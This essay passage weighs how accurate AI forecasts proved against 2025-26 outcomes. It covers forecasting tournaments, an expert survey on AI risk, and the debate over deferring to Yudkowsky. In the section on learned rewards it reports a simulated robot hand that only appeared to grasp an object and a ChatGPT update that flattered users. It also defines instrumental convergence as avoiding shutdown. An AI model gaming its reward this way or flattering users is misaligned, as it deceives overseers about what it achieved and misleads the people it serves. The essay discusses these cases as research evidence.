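| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

People in different occupations clearly predicted different dates, though the groups are tiny. The table can't show whose dates were better, because most of them are still in the future. It also covers only people who chose to make a public prediction, and AI Impacts found that such people named dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys. Those who make public predictions can therefore make their whole field look rash. Early predictions differed in the same way. All six predictions in the database from before 1980 were for human-level AI within 30 years, yet most of the computer scientists in Michie's 1972 poll did not expect it by 2014.

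### The 2022 tournament

A better test asks many people the same questions and waits for the answers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people for a four-month tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts on the subjects in question. The others were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, who seldom have credentials in the subject. The organizers rewarded accuracy and also rewarded written reasons that improved other people's forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

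By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what AI went on to do:

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
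| Its score on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups were surprised, but the experts were less so. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the columns:

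(21.4 / 9.3) × (25.0 / 7.2) × (43.5 / 20.1) × (8.6 / 2.3) ≈ 65.

If the four results were independent, they would be 65 times more likely on the experts' figures. But rapid progress in language models explains all four, so they amount to little more than one observation, and the result in any single row is only two to four times more likely on the experts' figures.

The experts may also have tended to expect fast progress in their own fields, which made their forecasts on climate technology less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but members of both groups typically failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

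The gap between experts and superforecasters was wider on extinction. Experts put the chance that AI would cause it by 2100 at 3% and superforecasters put it at 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*. The experts' better accuracy on the AI questions is little reason to prefer their figure. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on short-range forecasts and their views on long-term risks.

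### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

AI progress then exceeded most forecasts again. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggested reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

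His clearest example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In August 2025 Todd predicted that the best AI would solve 32% of them by the end of 2026, more than most people on the same forecasting panel predicted. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it passed $100 billion by July.

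The largest error was about original mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers with papers at leading conferences when AI would solve an important open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who had predicted this kind of progress. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had called that forecast "pure fantasy".

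Todd gave two reasons for his own misses. He had assumed that progress, which sped up in 2024, would slow partway back to the older trend. He had also misjudged how scores grow. If a score keeps doubling, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a steady trend can look slow at first. Neither mistake comes from a lack of credentials, so experts can make them too.

Most people, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by 2026.

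Todd chose which forecasts to score, and he had an earlier article about AGI by 2030 to defend. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is less favorable to the optimists. It tracks twelve of the most prominent public predictions, and only one of the five it had settled by August came true. The failures included Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would soon be obsolete. Hinton's Turing Award did not make him a good judge of how hospitals would use AI. The two tallies can both be right, because prominent public predictions tend to come from the most confident people.

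The scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent during 2027, is another useful check because it made many numerical predictions for the years before that. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted speed, and later raised the figure to 75%. At 75%, a change predicted to take twelve months would take sixteen. The scenario therefore overestimated the speed of progress, but by much less than most experts underestimated it. However, Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, and nobody can yet score the predictions about superintelligence.

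The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel that Todd joined, which will question experts, superforecasters and the public for three years. The panel should give a fairer comparison, since everyone on it answers the same questions before anybody knows the results.

### Do experts who know the arguments worry more?

Proponents of the argument for AI risk had long complained that AI researchers rejected it without having studied it. Severin Field tested how well researchers knew the argument in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference. Of the 111 who replied, about two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

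Of these experts, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence (the idea that most goals give a machine reasons to seek resources and avoid shutdown) or knew only the name. Another 21% knew it well or fairly well. By comparison, 2% were unfamiliar with logistic regression, a basic statistical method. The paper's abstract mistakenly says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence.

Experts who knew the safety literature were more worried. Field asked experts how well they knew the term "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI when people can't check all of its work. Only 15% of those who knew it well agreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Experts more familiar with instrumental convergence were also less likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity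 accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement. The survey can't show this, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger. Suppose that 20 of 100 researchers are worried, and that half of them read the literature, as do a tenth of the rest. Then 10 of the 18 readers would be worried, compared with 10 of the 82 non-readers, even if reading changed nobody's mind.

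| | Worried | Not worried | Share worried |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Have read the literature | 10 | 8 | 56% |
| Have not read it | 10 | 72 | 12% |

Readers in this example are more than four times as likely to be worried, although the literature had no effect on anyone. Field's sample included about ten AI safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship that Field had also attended. They knew the terms and were far more concerned than the academics, so they alone could have produced much of the correlation.

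Field also ran an experiment that avoids this problem. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings, including an argument by Stuart Russell and a magazine article that did not mention extinction, and asked the same questions before and after. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but he could not distinguish the change from chance. Only 87 people answered both sets of questions, about 22 per reading, and each text took less than five minutes to read. The experiment suggests that one short argument seldom changes an expert's mind, but it did not test the effect of a month of study.

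The survey also gives critics some support, because the most worried participants knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. Each camp was therefore right that the other had gaps in its knowledge. But Field didn't ask for forecasts that could be scored later, so his results don't show which gaps lead to worse predictions.

### The case against deferring to Yudkowsky

Averages are also little help in deciding whether to trust a particular person. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, thought many people believed this mainly because Yudkowsky did. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel argued that they should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had thought about AI risk for a long time.

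Garfinkel described two of Yudkowsky's predictions that had plainly failed. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to end in extinction unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 he thought his own small team would build a superhuman AI, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel also thought Yudkowsky had been wrong in his 2008 debate with Hanson, when he imagined a few programmers making the breakthrough in a basement and needing good ideas more than computing power. Progress since then has used enormous amounts of computing power and data, which fits Hanson's side better. But Hanson had praised CYC, a project to type common knowledge into a computer by hand, which Garfinkel considers a dead end.

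Garfinkel admitted that he had cherry-picked the failures. After reading the replies, he wrote that he had not done enough to defend his main conclusion and that he might drop one of his examples, which concerned coherence arguments. These are arguments, based on theorems about consistent choice, that a capable AI will act as if it were maximizing something. Other researchers had pointed out a more charitable reading of what Yudkowsky meant by them.

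The AI researcher Richard Ngo answered that in a new subject "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He argued that people with cleaner records had often made no bold claims, and that many researchers had moved towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident and wanted readers to tone down his probabilities, but still take his ideas seriously. Garfinkel replied that coming up with original ideas and judging their probability are different skills, so the first person to take an unpopular theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true.

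Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued that the exact probability can matter a great deal. Work to prevent engineered pandemics saves humanity only if AI doesn't destroy it anyway, so

value of the work = value if AI causes no extinction × (1 − chance that it does).

If the chance is 50%, the value falls by half. If it is 99.99%, a figure Shah had heard attributed to Yudkowsky, the value falls 10,000-fold. Ngo objected that people should not adopt this number while ignoring the rest of Yudkowsky's opinions. Yudkowsky also thought that extra money for AI safety would achieve little, so a donor who adopted all his views might not move the money there.

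Garfinkel was right about the use he had in mind, since many people had borrowed that one number. But nobody can calculate a success rate from his examples, because he picked them for being failures. There is also no long list of scored successes to compare them with. In a 2021 conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had made any predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would do before AGI arrived. Yudkowsky could think of none in particular, and said his theory did not usually let him predict such things. That may be honest, but it gives outsiders little evidence for trusting him about the final step.

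### The early technical claims

Yudkowsky and his critics took definite positions on how AI would work, and late 2026 is a reasonable time to check them. The table lists who was on each side of four claims from the earlier disputes.

| Claim | Who held it | Who doubted it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General AI will come from a precise theory of intelligence | Yudkowsky, self-taught | Hanson, economist and former AI researcher |
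| Advanced AI can stay a tool that only displays answers | Karnofsky, charity evaluator; Etzioni, head of an AI institute, made a related argument | Yudkowsky; Tallinn, programmer and co-founder of Skype |
| Rewards learned from human reactions will give AI good values | Hibbard, university scientist | Yudkowsky |
| Human-level abilities are many decades away | Brooks, former head of MIT's AI laboratory; most researchers in the 2016 survey | Good, statistician; Davison, professor of robot vision |

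The claim about theory did badly, because engineers built very capable AI before anybody had a precise theory of why it works. Language models start training without a dictionary or any rules of grammar, and learn what words mean by getting better at predicting the next one. A 2026 Fortune excerpt from Robert Wright's book *The God Test* quotes a 2018 lecture in which Hinton said that systems work much better when people put no knowledge of language into them.

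Yudkowsky and the experts behind CYC both wrongly thought that people would have to supply a machine's knowledge explicitly. Yudkowsky had allowed that someone with enough computing power might stumble into general AI, but he did not expect it. In 2021 he told Ngo that the language model GPT-3 was some evidence for Amodei's view, because Amodei had made something close to an advance prediction. He still had ideas for general AI that went beyond making the same models larger. His separate claim that people need a precise theory to make a superintelligence safe remains open.

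Yudkowsky and Tallinn were right about tools. Software that only displays answers remains common, and a chatbot that explains a tax form is close to what Karnofsky described. But developers also wanted programs that act, and many AI agents now work much like the "master" program Tallinn warned of in 2011. A language model predicts a useful next command, and an ordinary program runs it and returns the result to the model, which then predicts the next command.

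Todd counts such surrounding software among the four main causes of recent progress. He also cites the research group METR, which measures the length of the longest software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they take skilled people. Most forecasters expected that length to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did in April.

Karnofsky knew little about AI when he wrote, while Etzioni ran a research institute, so better credentials did not lead to the better answer. A narrower form of Etzioni's point still has some force. An agent that carries out a user's instructions need not have lasting goals of its own, and 37% of the experts in Field's survey agreed that future AIs would be tools without such goals.

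Hibbard and Yudkowsky were both partly right about learned rewards. In 2017 six researchers, including Paul Christiano, Legg and Amodei, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which was better. A neural network learned to predict the choices, and its predictions became the reward for a second program. The method taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognize but hard to define. Companies later used the same method to make chatbots helpful. The method resembles Hibbard's revised design of 2004, in which human agreement would train the recognizer.

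Reward gaming appeared almost at once. One simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to grasp it. A mild version of Yudkowsky's chirping speakers appeared in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users excessively, even praising bad ideas. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

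A small model shows why the method can work and fail together. Suppose that

learned reward = real quality + error,

where quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. If training selects answers that score 4 points above average, their real quality is on average 2 points above average, and the other 2 points are error. The answers improve, but so does the program's skill at exploiting mistakes in the reward. If very large errors are more common than very large gains in quality, harder selection eventually finds almost nothing but errors. The outcome thus depends on how good the reward is and how hard the program pushes on it. Today's systems can't show whether any learned reward would be good enough for a superintelligence.

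People on both sides were wrong about the last claim, on dates. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, and Yudkowsky's dates of 2008 and 2010 also passed. Brooks had seen no need to worry about malevolent AI for a few hundred years, but twelve years later AI was solving research problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. The prediction of "many decades away" was wrong for mathematics and much of programming.

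The 2016 survey's date of 2061 may still be right, because it was for a stricter standard: machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI had not met that standard by late 2026, and its small effect on employment suggests that it was still well short. Davison and Brooks had both spent their careers on robots but made very different guesses. Davison, who in 2015 thought superhuman AI was possible within 20 or 30 years, looks closer to right than Brooks.

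The claim that AI could cause a catastrophe is untested. The fact that it has not happened by 2026 tells us very little, since most people who fear it expected it only after AI became able to overpower humanity. If an alarmed person and a sceptic would both have given a 99% chance of getting through 2026 safely, then the evidence multiplies the odds between their views by

0.99 / 0.99 = 1,

which leaves them unchanged. Flattering chatbots and deceptive robot hands are evidence that training can produce unintended behaviour. They are much weaker evidence that engineers will fail to notice and correct it in a system that could do irreversible harm.

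The tournament's next questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he has, that would support the experts' view of the speed of progress, but it would not show whether AGI is dangerous.
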